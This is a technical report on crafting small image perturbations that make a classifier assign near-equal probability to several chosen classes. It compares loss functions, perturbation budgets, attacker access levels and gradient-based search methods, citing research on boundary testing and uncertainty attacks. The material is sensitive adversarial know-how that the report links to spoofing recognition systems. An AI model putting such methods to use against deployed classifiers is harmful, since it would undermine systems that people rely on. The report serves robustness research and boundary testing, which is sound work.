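# Crafting inputs that lie near several classifier decision boundaries at once

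## What it means for an input to lie between several classes

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Small deliberate changes to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, can make a classifier assign it to the wrong class, a widely studied weakness. This report covers a less common use of such changes, in which someone alters an image slightly so that the classifier gives nearly equal probability to several classes chosen in advance, such as cat, dog and fox, and little to the rest. Geometrically, the altered image lies close to a place where the regions of those classes meet. Researchers make such inputs to test how classifiers behave at the edges of their classes, and the technique is also relevant to spoofing, which means presenting false samples to a recognition system. The relevant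 work is spread across several literatures that use different names and often solve slightly different problems.

### Logits, softmax and the predicted class

Most current image classifiers are neural networks. The network receives the image as a long list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and computes one raw score per class. This score is the logit, written z_i for class i. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

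p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_C))

where C is the number of classes. The probabilities are all positive and sum to 1. The class with the highest logit also has the highest probability, and that class is the prediction. With logits of 3 for cat, dog and fox and 0 for truck, softmax gives each animal 32.8% and the truck 1.6%.

Class probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, and the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits: p_i / p_j = exp(z_i − z_j). Two classes have equal probability exactly when their logits are equal, so papers can describe a tie using either logits or probabilities. A gap of 0.1 makes one class about 10% more probable than the other.

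### Decision boundaries and junctions

Two classes i and j get the same score on the inputs where z_i = z_j. If an image consists of d numbers, these inputs form a surface of d − 1 dimensions, as Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) describe in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*. Class i scores higher on one side of the surface, and class j scores higher on the other.

For anyone who cares about predictions, it is more useful to define a decision boundary as the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score than to count every tie. If the probabilities are 90% cat, 5% dog and 5% fox, a slight change to the image can break the tie between dog and fox, but the prediction is still cat. *Dynamics to decision* (Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki, 2026) therefore requires p_i = p_j to be the maximum over all classes, and states that a lower tie is not an active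 decision boundary. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) imposes the same condition. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) does too, and for exact ties it draws the label at random from the tied classes. *Boundary-Aware Quantization* (Kiselev, 2026) uses "boundary" more broadly, for the whole set z_a = z_b, which includes ties below the highest score.

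Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, define the boundary by behaviour instead, counting a point as lying between i and j if an arbitrarily small change can switch the prediction from one to the other. This automatically excludes the 5% tie, but it works less well where several classes meet, because it compares the label at the point itself with the labels nearby. If cat, dog and fox all tie and the program returns "cat", the definition, read literally, places the point between cat and dog and between cat and fox but not between dog and fox, whereas definitions by score treat all three classes alike.

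A point where three or more classes tie for the highest score is a junction. For a set S of k classes it has to satisfy two conditions:

- all the logits z_i with i in S are equal;
- every class outside S has a lower logit.

The first condition needs only k − 1 equations, each setting one class in S equal to a shared reference class. For ten classes, that means 9 equations instead of one for each of the 45 pairs. Kiselev writes junctions this way and allows a tolerance, so a point qualifies when no gap to the reference class exceeds a stated amount. The second condition needs a separate check, because a search that satisfied only the equations could end with three classes tied at 5% each and a fourth far ahead.

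Each further equation makes the tie easier to break. Kiselev illustrates this with a model in the plane, where a point has coordinates u and v and four classes have the scores u, v, −u and −v + δ. At δ = 0, all four tie at the origin. Any positive δ splits that point into two junctions of three classes each, a distance δ apart, and the four-way tie disappears. This happens because a four-way tie imposes three equations and a plane has only two coordinates to adjust. An image has thousands of coordinates, so flat drawings of class regions probably make many-way ties look rarer than they are. Even so, a given junction may not exist. *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* (2023) points out that two classes may share no boundary because other classes lie between them, and suggests planes and alligators as a likely pair.

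A junction also doesn't determine how much probability the tied classes hold. With ten classes, three could tie at 12% each while the other seven have a little over 9% each, leaving 64% of the probability outside the tie. Some papers set stricter conditions. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weissl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) defines the boundary among a set of classes by giving each of them a probability of one divided by their number. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) aims for target vectors such as (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, …, 0). Both conditions put all of the probability on the chosen classes. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so a network can only approach such a target unless the set contains every class.

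### The size of the change and the attacker's access

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ that someone adds to an input x to alter the classifier's output. Its size is normally limited by a perturbation budget, which is stated in terms of a norm, a rule for measuring δ. The L2 norm is the ordinary length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each colour value. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call L-infinity the most commonly used norm in the literature.

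The L-infinity and L2 norms permit quite different changes. Colour values usually run from 0 to 1, and an 8-bit image file stores them in steps of 1/255, so an L-infinity budget of 3/255 lets every value move by three steps. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours, moving all 150,528 values by three steps produces an L2 norm of about 4.6, which *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) rounds up to 5. An L2 budget of 4.6 would also allow someone to switch about twenty values from 0 to 1. The L-infinity budget rules that out, so a result under one norm gives little information about the other unless someone converts it.

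The changed image must also have valid pixel values. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes an attack on models that answer questions about pictures. Each optimisation step clips every pixel value to within 8/255 of the original and to the range 0 to 1, and the attack then saves its results as 8-bit files. Of 120,000 such files, 7,042 were identical to the unmodified image because rounding erased the whole change. Rounding matters more for someone seeking a tie than for someone seeking a wrong answer, since even a small shift in the logits breaks an exact equality. In practice, a tie always means a tie within some tolerance, and it should be measured on the saved file.

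What an attacker can find also depends on access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the answers. In gray-box attacks, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's architecture but not its parameters. With white-box access, an attacker can compute gradients, which measure how each logit responds to a small change in each colour value. NIST further divides black-box attacks into score-based ones, where the system returns its confidence scores or logits, and decision-based ones, where it returns only the predicted label. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) addresses the decision-based setting.

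For inputs between classes, it matters a lot whether an attacker sees scores or only labels. An attacker who sees scores can detect a tie from a single input, but one who sees only labels has to infer the boundary from two nearby inputs that receive different labels.

### How the goal differs from an ordinary attack

An ordinary attack pushes an input across a decision boundary into another class. *VoteAlign* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks, uses a typical untargeted setting. The classifier labels the original image correctly, and an attacker with white-box access and an L-infinity budget of 3/255 looks for a version that gets any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses which wrong label. An untargeted attack succeeds if any wrong class's logit exceeds the correct class's, and a targeted attack succeeds if the chosen class's logit exceeds all the others. Both conditions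 are inequalities, so any input that satisfies them succeeds, however far it is past the boundary.

An input lies where several decision boundaries meet only if the scores of the classes involved are equal, so overshooting that point spoils the result. By the usual standard, an attack succeeds if it changes a cat image until the classifier labels it a dog with 99% confidence. Along the way, the image passes through a tie between cat and another class, but it ends far from any tie.

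Some ordinary attacks stop near a boundary. DeepFool, which Mickisch and colleagues use to estimate how far images lie from the boundary, replaces the classifier with a linear approximation, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The end point is close to a tie between two classes, but the procedure doesn't control how close a third class is to joining that tie. Fawzi and colleagues note that the shortest perturbation that reaches a boundary meets it at a right angle. Moving in that direction closes the gap between two classes efficiently but has no particular tendency to close the gap with a third. DeepFool results are therefore near-ties between two classes, and a three-way tie among them would be accidental.

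### Output ties, distance and human ambiguity

Three claims about an image are separate but easy to confuse: that the classifier gives several classes equal probability, that the image is close to the boundaries between those classes, and that the image is ambiguous.

An input can be nearly tied between two classes and still need a large change before the prediction changes. Kiselev estimates the distance from x to the surface where classes a and b tie, to first order, as the logit gap divided by the length of the gap's gradient. A gap of 0.1 with a gradient of length 0.01 puts the surface about 10 units away. This is a hundred times further than for an input with a gap of 5 and a gradient of length 50, which is about 0.1 units from the surface.

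Ngnawé and colleagues compared the gap between an input's two highest logits with its estimated distance to the decision boundary, since the exact distance is intractable for deep networks. They tested mainly models trained to resist attacks, on the small-image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found a strong correlation, up to 0.86, for all but two of them. This is decent support for using the logit gap to judge closeness in a robust model, if the correlation is first checked for that model, but it covers only the top two classes. The researchers warn that the distances may mean little for standard models, because every image lies close to a boundary, including those the network classifies correctly.

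An input can also be close to several boundaries without being near a point where they meet. Suppose class A occupies a thin slab with B on one side and C on the other. Let t be the position across the slab, and let the logits be 0 for A, 100(t − 0.1) for B and −100(t + 0.1) for C. At t = 0 the input is 0.1 away from both boundaries, but the logits of B and C are both −10, so A has more than 99.9% of the probability. No value of t makes all three logits equal. A method that finds inputs near several boundaries may therefore not find inputs near a point where those boundaries meet.

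An input that lies between several classes for a network may not look ambiguous to people. If an invisible perturbation to a cat picture ties the network's scores for cat, dog and fox, people still see a cat. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) uses "truly ambiguous" for inputs that admit several classes according to expert human judgment. It also tested supervisors, programs that monitor a network and flag uncertain inputs, and found that those best at detecting true ambiguity did worse on adversarial, invalid and out-of-distribution inputs, and vice versa. Human and network uncertainty can be very weakly related even for images generated to lie on a network's boundaries. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a rank correlation of only 0.08 between one network's uncertainty and that of human viewers, before they retrained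 the network on the viewers' answers.

### Names for the problem

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) listed "confidence reduction", which introduces ambiguity between classes, as a goal separate from misclassification. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) still described this goal as unexplored in the adversarial-example literature. Since then, researchers have used various terms. Fort and colleagues write about class boundary manifolds, and Weissl and colleagues about boundary testing. *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) refers to uncertain examples and high-entropy examples, where entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) uses the term underconfidence examples, and *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) refers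 to inflating predictive entropy.

These names refer to overlapping but different goals. An uncertain example is meant to receive equal probability for all of the network's classes, as is an example made with the entropy attack of 2025. A high-entropy example may end up between whichever few classes are easiest to reach, and an underconfidence example must still be classified correctly. Of these works, only those of Fort and colleagues and of Weissl and colleagues define the target for any chosen set of classes, but the tool Weissl and colleagues built targets only the original class and the one the classifier ranks second.

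## Stating the goal as an optimisation problem

To find an input that lies between chosen classes, researchers usually define a loss, a number that is lowest when the classifier's output has the shape they want. An optimiser then changes the image until the loss stops falling. Some papers instead maximise an objective, which is equivalent to minimising its negative. The choice of loss needs care because several plausible formulas reach their best value somewhere other than the intended tie.

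### Mass and evenness

The target subset S is the chosen set of k classes. Two quantities describe how close an output is to the goal. The subset mass m is the total probability of the classes in S. The within-subset distribution q is those probabilities divided by m, so they sum to 1. A perfect result has m = 1 and every entry of q equal to 1/k.

Suppose a classifier has four classes with logits of 3, 1, 1 and 0, and S is the first three classes. Softmax gives p = (0.757, 0.1025, 0.1025, 0.038). The total probability mass on S is 0.962, close to the maximum of 1, but the first class still dominates within S, where the renormalised distribution q is about (0.787, 0.107, 0.107).

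A loss that measures only the total probability on two classes can rate a lopsided split as highly as an even one. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated faces that are hard for a network to classify as one of two emotions, such as anger or fear. The loss printed in the paper multiplies the network's probabilities by a target distribution and reverses the sign. With a target of one half on each emotion, the loss is −m/2, where m is the two emotions' combined probability, so a 50/50 split scores the same as 98/2. The team dealt with this by filtering the faces afterwards, keeping only those for which the network's activation for each of the two emotions exceeded that emotion's 75th percentile in RAF-DB, a standard set of face images. This filter ensures a minimum activation for both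 emotions but doesn't make them equal.

The same researchers did separate mass from evenness when they analysed how people labelled the images. They counted an image as a success if the two intended emotions together drew more than 60% of the answers and each drew more than 25%. If the pair passed 60% but one emotion fell short of 25%, they called the result "bias", and anything below 60% was a failure. Wei and colleagues used the same three categories for handwritten digits, with thresholds of 80% and 10%, so a 90/10 split counts as a success there but as bias under the rule for faces. Both rules apply to human answers, but similar pairs of thresholds would work for a classifier's output.

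### Cross-entropy to equal probabilities

The most direct loss compares p with the distribution u, which gives 1/k to each class in S and 0 to every other class. The cross-entropy between them is the average of −log p_i over the classes in S, where log is the natural logarithm. Fort and colleagues minimise this loss for their multi-class targets, and Wei and colleagues for pairs of digits. The lowest possible cross-entropy is log k, or 1.099 for three classes, so a loss that levels off near 1.1 may mean the search has succeeded.

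Subtracting log k gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(u, p), a measure of how far p is from u that is zero only when they are equal. It splits neatly into mass and evenness. For any class in S, p_i = m q_i, so

KL(u, p) = Σ (1/k) log[(1/k) / (m q_i)], summed over S

= −log m + Σ (1/k) log[(1/k) / q_i]

= −log m + KL(u, q).

The term −log m penalises probability outside S, and KL(u, q) penalises unevenness inside it. In the example, −log 0.962 is 0.039 and KL(u, q) is 0.474, so unevenness accounts for more than nine tenths of the total loss of 0.513.

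The same algebra appears in knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher". *Decoupled Knowledge Distillation* (Zhao et al., 2022) splits the usual KL loss into a part for the probability of the correct class and a part for the distribution among the other classes. *CAKD* (2024) makes the split for a chosen group of classes, and its formula reduces to the one above when u replaces the teacher's output. *Triage knowledge distillation for speaker verification* (2026) makes a finer split, with separate probability masses for the correct class, a set of likely confusions and a background of unlikely classes.

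One reason to make the split is that each part can then have its own weight, as in −a log m + b KL(u, q). To see what the weights do, it helps to look at the gradient, which tells the optimiser how the loss responds to each logit. Up to a constant, KL(u, p) equals log Σ exp(z_i) minus the average logit in S. Differentiating with respect to z_j gives

∂KL(u, p)/∂z_j = p_j − u_j.

In the example, the gradient with respect to the logits is (0.424, −0.231, −0.231, 0.038). An optimiser moves against the gradient, so it lowers the first logit, raises the second and third, and slightly lowers the fourth. To get the gradient with respect to the image, it multiplies each entry by the gradient of that logit with respect to the image and adds the results.

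*DeepKD* (2025) derives separate gradients for the parts of a distillation loss, and doing the same here shows that the evenness and mass terms can conflict. For logit j, the gradient of the evenness term is q_j − u_j inside S and zero outside. The gradient of the mass term is p_j − q_j inside S, which equals −(1 − m)q_j, and p_j outside. The mass term therefore raises the logits in S in proportion to q_j, so the class that already leads gets the biggest increase. In the example, the mass term alone raises the first logit about seven times as strongly as the second. A heavy weight on mass can therefore make the output less even, at least early in a search.

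The order of the arguments in the divergence also matters. KL(p, u) divides by the entries of u, which are zero outside S. Since softmax gives every class a nonzero probability, KL(p, u) is infinite whenever S leaves out a class, and only KL(u, p) works in that case. When S contains all C classes, both orders are finite, but KL(p, u) equals log C minus the entropy of p and so has the drawbacks of entropy described below.

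Ordered top-K attacks, which make a classifier rank K chosen wrong classes first in a chosen order, use a closely related loss. *Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (Zhang and Wu, 2019) minimises the KL divergence to a designed distribution, plus a penalty on the size of the change. Using a uniform distribution over the K classes instead would turn this into a search for a tie. But under the definition in *QuadAttack* (2023), an attack succeeds if the top K classes match the list in order, even if their probabilities are as unequal as 90%, 8% and 1%. The definition also excludes the correct class from the list, whereas a tie may well include it.

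### Entropy and two traps

The entropy of the whole output, H = −Σ p_i log p_i, measures how undecided the classifier is. It runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to log C, when all C classes are equal. The first problem with maximising it is that the formula treats all classes alike, whether or not they are in S. With ten classes, a perfect tie among three gives H = log 3 = 1.099, while a tie among all ten gives log 10 = 2.303. An optimiser can therefore raise entropy beyond the three-way tie by moving probability out of S. At the overall optimum, the three chosen classes hold only 30% of the probability.

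The gradient shows how the drift happens. Raising z_j increases p_j at a rate of p_j(1 − p_j) and lowers every other p_i at a rate of p_i p_j. Putting these rates into the formula for H gives

∂H/∂z_j = −p_j (log p_j + H).

This is positive whenever p_j is below exp(−H), so maximising entropy raises the logit of every class below that level, whether or not the class is in S. In the four-class example, H is about 0.80 and exp(−H) is about 0.45, so the second, third and fourth logits all go up. The fourth class isn't in S, and cross-entropy lowers its logit.

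Entropy is a poor loss to start with on a confident classifier because its gradient is almost zero. In the formula, the factor p_j is almost zero for an unlikely class. For the dominant class, p_j is close to 1, but log p_j and H are both almost zero. With logits of 20, 0, 0 and 0, the largest entry of the entropy gradient is about 0.00000012. The largest entry of the cross-entropy gradient, p − u, with the same three classes in S, is 0.67, more than five million times as large. The cross-entropy gradient stays large because u is far from a confident prediction. If one member of S has nearly all the probability, its entry of p − u is about 1 − 1/k, which is at least one half. The gradient with respect to the image can still vanish if the logits barely respond to the pixels.

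The small factor p_j also slows the drift. Near a tie among three classes, a fourth with a probability of one in a million gets hardly any push, so a search of limited length may stop there. This may explain why the high-entropy examples of Yuan and colleagues spread along the boundaries of a small test problem instead of gathering where all the classes meet. Their uncertain examples did gather there, but the printed formula for those is KL(p, uniform), and by the identity above, minimising it is equivalent to maximising entropy. The two objectives can differ only if the code used the other order, KL(uniform, p).

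Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, measure uncertainty by entropy but raise it by minimising cross-entropy to the uniform vector over all classes. Maximising entropy and minimising this cross-entropy have the same optimum. The choice of cross-entropy makes sense given the gradients, although it still produces ties among all classes rather than a chosen few.

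Restricting the entropy sum, with terms −p_i log p_i, to the classes in S creates a second problem, because maximising it can leave probability outside S. The function −p log p peaks at p = 1/e, or 0.368, and then falls. With two classes in S, the sum is largest when both have this probability. It is then 0.736, compared with 0.693 for an even 50/50 split, and the remaining 0.264 of the probability lies outside S. If a single third class holds all of that remainder, its probability is not far below those of the other two.

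For k = 3 or more, the classes in S cannot all have probability 0.368, where the peak lies, because the total would exceed 1. The optimum is then an even split with no probability outside S. For three classes, though, the formula penalises probability outside S only weakly. If each class has 0.3 and the remaining 0.1 lies outside S, the sum is 1.084 instead of 1.099, a loss of 0.015. For the same output, the term −log m in the cross-entropy is 0.105.

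Dividing by m before taking the entropy removes the problem, but the entropy of q does not depend on the mass m. Three classes with a probability of one in a million each would still give the maximum entropy. A usable objective is therefore to maximise H(q) + λ log m, where λ sets the weight of the mass term.

Maximising H(q) differs from using cross-entropy mainly in how it treats a class whose logit stays far below the others. Suppose two of three classes tie and the third has a logit 10 lower. H(q) is then about 0.69, only 0.41 short of its maximum, while KL(u, q) is 2.93 and keeps growing as the third logit falls. Cross-entropy is the better choice when every member of S has to be part of the tie. H(q) penalises an unreachable class less, but its gradient vanishes when a single member of S dominates, as does the gradient of the whole-output entropy.

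### Working with logit gaps

Classes tie when their logits are equal, so a loss can use the logits directly. One such loss is the sum of the squared differences between the logit of each class in S and the average logit over S. Its gradient with respect to each of these logits is twice that logit's difference from the average. For the logits 3, 1 and 1, the average is 1.67, the loss is 2.67 and the gradient is (2.67, −1.33, −1.33).

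Near a tie, this loss is almost equivalent to cross-entropy. KL(u, q) is approximately half the variance of the logits in S, so dividing the sum of squares by 2k should come close to it. The example gives 0.444 against an exact value of 0.474, even though its first class is still two units ahead. Far from a tie, the two losses differ more. With logits of 20, 0 and 0 in S, the squared loss has a gradient of 26.7 on the first logit, while no entry of the cross-entropy gradient, p − u, can exceed 1. The squared loss's gradient therefore doesn't level off as the gaps grow, but the class furthest from the average can dominate the search.

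Squared gaps also need a second term, because classes outside S don't enter the formula. *IPGuard* (2019), a method that uses inputs near a network's boundaries to identify stolen copies of it, covers both the tie and the outside classes in its loss, which for classes i and j is

max(0, z_i − z_j + κ) + max(0, z_t − z_i),

where z_t is the highest logit of any other class and κ is a chosen margin. Each term is a hinge, which is zero once its condition holds. The search starts from an input that the classifier assigns to class i and stops when the loss reaches zero. This is a one-sided condition. The loss is equally zero at a point far inside class j, so the result lies near the boundary only because the search stops as soon as it gets across. The hinge on z_t is worth borrowing for larger sets, but the gaps inside S need a two-sided loss.

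*Bayes-TrEx* (Booth, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar pair of conditions on probabilities. For two classes i and j, they aim for a difference of 0 between p_i and p_j, and for the smaller of the two to exceed the highest probability among the other classes by 0.5. Both conditions can be met exactly only if p_i and p_j are each 0.5 and every other class has probability 0. This takes two target numbers, whereas a full target vector needs one per class. On handwritten digits, their samples for 1 and 7 averaged a probability of 0.49 for each.

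There is good evidence from ordinary targeted attacks that gradient methods do better with logit gaps than with probability gaps. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared seven losses on 1,000 attacks against a digit classifier. Two of the losses measured how far the best other class led the target, one in logits and the other in probabilities. When the target was the class hardest to reach, the logit version succeeded every time and the probability version 18% of the time, with the same method of keeping pixels valid. Cross-entropy to the target label also always succeeded but needed larger changes, with an average L2 norm of 7.76 against 6.03 for the logit gap. None of the seven losses is designed to produce a tie between classes, so the ranking may differ for that goal. Probability gaps will probably still work poorly, because softmax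 flattens them whatever the goal.

The scale of logits is arbitrary. Dividing them all by 100 changes no predicted label but shrinks every gap a hundredfold. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes a CIFAR-10 network for which the gradient of cross-entropy to the correct label was zero for almost every pixel value, and a 100-step attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work. The paper proposes a loss that divides the gap between the correct class and its best rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. That ratio doesn't depend on scale, but it is unsuitable for a three-way tie, where the top three logits are equal and the denominator goes to zero. Dividing by the lead of S over the best outside class would avoid this, as long as the lead is positive.

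### Limiting the change

With only a loss, the optimiser could turn the image into anything. There are three common ways to limit the change δ, each used to answer a somewhat different question.

The budget version minimises the loss while keeping the norm of δ below a fixed ε. Ledda and colleagues use it with L-infinity budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet photographs. This makes it easy to compare classifiers by the evenness reached at a given budget. Since δ = 0 always satisfies the limit, the optimiser always returns an image, but that image may be far from a tie.

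In the minimum-norm version, the goal is instead to find the smallest δ for which no two logits in S differ by more than a tolerance τ and every logit outside S is at least κ lower than those inside. The norm of this δ gives a distance from the original image to the tie, but such a δ may not exist.

Rounding in saved images is one reason for the tolerance. Booth and colleagues point out another: the set of exact solutions can have zero volume, so a random search almost never lands on it and gets no guidance from outside. They accept outputs scattered around the target with a standard deviation of 0.05 instead. A tolerance on logits is easy to interpret, because it caps the ratio between any two probabilities in S at exp(τ). The margin κ controls mass. If all classes in S tie and all the others sit exactly κ lower, then

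m = k / (k + (C − k) exp(−κ)).

κ has to be about 3.8 to guarantee that three classes out of ten together get 95% of the probability. With a thousand classes, it has to be about 8.8, because the small probabilities of the other 997 add up.

The penalty version minimises the size of δ plus a constant c times the loss. Carlini and Wagner use it because it is easier to optimise than a problem with a strict condition on the output. The image barely changes if c is small, and changes more than necessary if c is large. They recommend the smallest c that meets the goal, which they find by binary search. In 70% of cases on digit images, the resulting distance was within 5% of the best they found, and in 98% it was within 30%.

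A squared penalty never quite closes the gap between two classes, so it can't produce an exact tie. Suppose the gap starts at g and shrinks by a for each unit of change r. Minimising r² + c(g − ar)² leaves a gap of g / (1 + ca²). With g = 2 and a = 1, c = 10 leaves 0.18, enough to make one class 20% more probable than the other, and c = 100 leaves 0.02. A penalty that is zero within the tolerance τ and grows linearly beyond it, such as max(0, gap − τ), can reach zero at a finite c, so the rule of taking the smallest successful c still applies.

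*Trustworthy Actionable Perturbations* (Friedbaum, Adiga and Tandon, 2024) uses all three versions together to find changes to loan applications and similar records that would bring a better outcome. The method limits the cost of the changes and sets a tolerance for the distance to a target set of outputs. It then searches with a penalty, adjusting the penalty's weight until the result meets the required limit. The target set requires the total probability of the desirable classes to exceed some level. Applied to S, this would constrain the total probability but not how evenly it is spread, so a tie would need a further condition on the gaps. The experiments also illustrate why it helps to aim for a target set instead of a class. For one law student, a conventional method suggested changes that raised the predicted chance of passing the bar exam to 95% when the goal was 85%.

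In every version, the pixels have to stay in their valid range. With an L-infinity budget, each value x_i can move only between max(0, x_i − ε) and min(1, x_i + ε), so a black pixel can only get brighter. Carlini and Wagner compare three ways of keeping values between 0 and 1. Clipping the image after every step is simple but interferes with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next. Clipping inside the loss can leave a pixel stuck beyond the limit, where its gradient is zero. The third method writes each pixel as (tanh(w_i) + 1)/2 and optimises w_i, which keeps every value valid. The choice of method made little difference for the best losses.

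Some researchers also require the predicted label to stay the same, so that a user who sees only the label notices nothing. Ledda and colleagues describe an earlier attack that lowers the probability of the predicted class without letting another class overtake it. *Calibration Attacks* (2024) imposes the same requirement and can also aim for a randomly chosen confidence. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) switches between lowering and raising confidence by changing one sign.

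None of these attacks specifies which classes should receive the probability taken from the predicted class. If the label must stay fixed while chosen classes tie, S has to include the original class. That rules out the setup of Fort and colleagues, who start from images of a class outside S. An exact tie only just satisfies the label condition, so it is safer to leave the original class ahead by less than the tolerance.

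The table compares the losses. Its third column describes the gradient with respect to the logits when one member of S has almost all the probability.

| Loss to minimise | Output at the optimum | Gradient at a confident start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy to u | Even on S, all mass in S | Large | One unreachable class can dominate the loss |
| −H(p), whole output | Even over all C classes | Almost zero | Drifts out of S |
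| Sum of p_i log p_i over S, not normalised | For k = 2, 0.368 each; for k ≥ 3, even on S | Almost zero | Leaves 0.264 outside S for k = 2; weak hold on mass for k = 3 |
| −H(q) − λ log m | Even on S, all mass in S | Almost zero | Can stall; tolerates a missing class |
| Squared logit gaps plus a hinge for outside classes | Any tie on S with the others at least κ lower | Grows with the gap | Depends on logit scale; mass depends on κ and C |
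| −m, mass only | Any split within S | Almost zero | No control of evenness |

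## Solving the problem with gradients

With white-box access, we can use gradients to find a tie either by reducing a loss in many small steps or by solving the equations that define the tie, z_i = z_j for the classes in S. Reducing a loss takes little code and works with almost any objective. Solving the equations can take far fewer steps and is designed to find a nearby tie, but it needs a gradient for each logit gap and fails when the equations are nearly redundant.

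A small example is enough to compare them. Suppose the input is x = (x1, x2, x3) and the classifier's four logits are 2 + x1, x2, x3 and −1. S is the first three classes, and the search starts from x = 0, where the logits are 2, 0, 0 and −1. Each logit is 1 lower than in the four-class example above, so the probabilities are the same.

### Reducing a loss step by step

Each coordinate in the example moves exactly one logit, so the cross-entropy gradient with respect to x is the first three entries of p − u, (0.424, −0.231, −0.231). A step against it at rate 1 gives x = (−0.424, 0.231, 0.231), and the gap between the first logit and the other two in S falls from 2 to 1.35. Later steps are shorter because the gradient shrinks as the output evens out. The gap drops below 0.1 after eight steps.

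For a search with a budget, the usual method is projected gradient descent, which pulls the image back inside the budget after every step:

```
x = x0, or a random point within the budget
repeat up to T times:
    d = gradient of the loss with respect to x
    L-infinity budget:  x = x - a * sign(d)
    L2 budget:          x = x - a * d / length(d)
    if x - x0 exceeds the budget, shrink it to fit
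    clip every pixel to the range 0 to 1
    if x passes the tie test and is the closest so far, store x
return the stored x, or report that the search failed
```

Here x0 is the original image and a is the step size. The tie test applies the tolerance τ within S and the margin κ to the outside classes. To fit an L-infinity budget ε, the program limits each pixel's change to ±ε. For an L2 budget, it scales the whole change down.

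The signed step moves every pixel by the same amount, which reduces the loss fastest when the budget limits only the largest change to any pixel. In the example, it moves x by (−a, a, a) and closes the gap by 2a. The smallest tie in the L-infinity norm is (−1, 1, 1), which signed steps reach exactly if a is 0.25. With a = 0.3, the gap goes from 2 to 1.4, 0.8, 0.2 and −0.4, and then alternates between 0.2 and −0.4. An ordinary attack could stop at −0.4, because the first class no longer leads. A search for a tie needs smaller steps near the end. One way to get them is to halve a whenever the loss stops falling.

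Steps of fixed L2 length have the same problem. Plain gradient steps avoid it when the learning rate is small enough, because they shrink as the gradient does, but they can be very slow where the gradient is small.

Gradient descent on cross-entropy continues after the three logits become equal. At that point, each class in S has probability m/3, slightly less than 1/3, so the three entries of p − u are equal and negative. Every further step raises all three logits by the same amount, which keeps them tied while probability moves out of the fourth class. The loss approaches log 3 but never reaches it. As shown below, the nearest tie in the example has a norm of 1.63 and puts 94% of the probability in S. Reaching 99% requires x = (0.50, 2.50, 2.50), with a norm of 3.57, and takes roughly 250 steps at rate 1. Keeping the change small therefore means deciding beforehand how much probability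 in S is enough and stopping there.

The original image is the natural starting point, except with an entropy loss, whose gradient is almost zero on an image the model classifies confidently. Random starts help because the loss of a deep network can have many local minima, and different starts may lead to different ties, but they can't help if the budget is too small. In the example, an L2 budget of 1 can't reduce the gap below 0.78, which leaves the first class 2.2 times as probable as each of the other two. If a search fails, repeating it with a larger budget helps show whether the budget was too small or the search was poor.

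### Adam, penalties and multipliers

Researchers often replace plain gradient steps with Adam, an optimiser that keeps a running average of past gradients and divides it by their typical size, separately for each coordinate. Adam's first step is therefore almost exactly a signed step. In the example, a learning rate of 1 takes x to (−1, 1, 1), which is a tie. With Adam's standard settings, the running average then carries x past the tie to (−1.64, 1.72, 1.72), where the first class trails by 1.36. That rate is far higher than anyone would use on images, but Adam also overshoots at normal rates, by a smaller amount.

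*QuadAttack* describes a related problem with ordered attacks. The first few steps enlarge the perturbation quickly, and momentum then makes it hard to shrink again. Resetting the optimiser's state after a few warm-up steps, such as five, significantly improved all the methods tested. Resetting would probably help a search for a tie too, and storing the best image found so far preserves it if later steps overshoot.

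Adam usually minimises the penalty version of the problem inside an outer loop that searches for the weight c. Papers describe the effort as "9×30", meaning nine values of c with 30 steps each.

As the previous section showed, a squared penalty on the logit gaps always leaves some gap, and raising c to shrink it makes the problem harder to optimise. The augmented Lagrangian method avoids this by adding a term λg for each gap g, where λ is called a multiplier. After each round of minimisation, the program adds the penalty weight times the remaining gap to λ. In the example, minimising half the squared norm plus half the squared gaps leaves a gap of 0.5. Three rounds of updating the multipliers and minimising again reduce the gap to 0.125, 0.031 and then 0.008, with the penalty weight fixed at 1.

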